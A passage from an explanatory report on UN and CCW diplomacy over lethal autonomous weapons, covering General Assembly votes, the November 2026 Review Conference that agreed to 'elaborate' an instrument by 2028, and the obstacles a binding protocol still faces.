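The CCW gives every party a veto, so supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Its resolutions on this subject are recommendations. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

The First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) says the resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the committee approved a new resolution, which the ICRC interprets as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, Anews reports. It received seven more votes than the 2025 resolution.

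Fewer states have said they are ready to negotiate from the Geneva text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 in August 2026, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session the total was 76, including 70 CCW parties, who make up 55% of the convention's membership.

The UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, almost all of them UN members. If 163 UN members voted for the October resolution, more than 90 CCW parties must have been among them. At least 20 of those parties had not declared themselves ready to negotiate from the Geneva text a month earlier. Some may have changed their minds, or been ready but not said so. Others probably found it easier to vote for a treaty in principle than to start negotiating from a particular text.

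### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties began their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, as the GGE's mandate was ending. These conferences happen only every five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a new protocol to the CCW and a one-year mandate to negotiate it. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

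Drawing on accounts by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations throughout the week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got around this by meeting informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks, aimed at optional guidelines. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

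Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. Their account is second-hand and anonymous, and many EU governments favoured such rules. The claim about Türkiye is believable, since Türkiye had said much the same publicly in September. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel, with Russia and the United States, among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement. The claim about Britain, Japan and South Korea has less support. In September Britain had asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", which doesn't commit it for or against binding rules.

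France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both had sponsored the European two-tier proposal of 2022. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had sponsored the proposal to start negotiations, softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

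Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of governmental experts will report back in 2028. The group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, but the decision does not mention such a protocol.

Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But she was disappointed that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out existing rules. That review was part of the conference's purpose and would have been useful at a time of several wars.

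### What the mandate leaves open

The word "elaborate" may matter less than those arguing about it assume. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal led by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, whereas an "instrument" could just as well be a declaration like the one from A Coruña. In that case, two more years of work would add little to what governments have already said.

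The parties also have to decide what the instrument will forbid. Thöni said the discussions would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. That resembles the two-tier approach. But the September text does not ban weapons that target people. Governments that think existing law is enough will also want the prohibited tier to contain only weapons that are already unlawful.

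This process is very unlikely to produce a rule on research. The mandate places the instrument under IHL, which mainly governs what armies do in war, and the governments most opposed to binding rules are also major developers of the technology. A rule on development is more plausible, because the December text had one, as does the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Its supporters would have to overcome the objections that led to its removal in September.

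Any party can still block the result in 2028. If each of the 128 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a binding protocol, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments do not act independently, and few like to be the only one objecting, but Russia has shown that it doesn't mind. Russia would not have to obey the protocol it was blocking, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. A state that stays out may still want to prevent a protocol, since a treaty can make its weapons harder to sell and its allies less willing to fight alongside forces that use them.

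Even an agreement in 2028 would take time to have legal effect, whereas armies in Ukraine change their drone software within weeks. A new CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took two years and nine months to enter into force. On the same timetable, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted in November 2028 would enter into force in August 2031, about 17 years after the CCW's parties first discussed the subject.

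Governments that don't want to wait could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Such a treaty could be stricter and arrive sooner, because no country would have a veto. But Russia told the September preparatory meeting that moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties, and five European countries bordering Russia have since left the mine treaty because they feared an invasion. The countries most likely to join a separate treaty on autonomous weapons are also the least likely to build many of these weapons.
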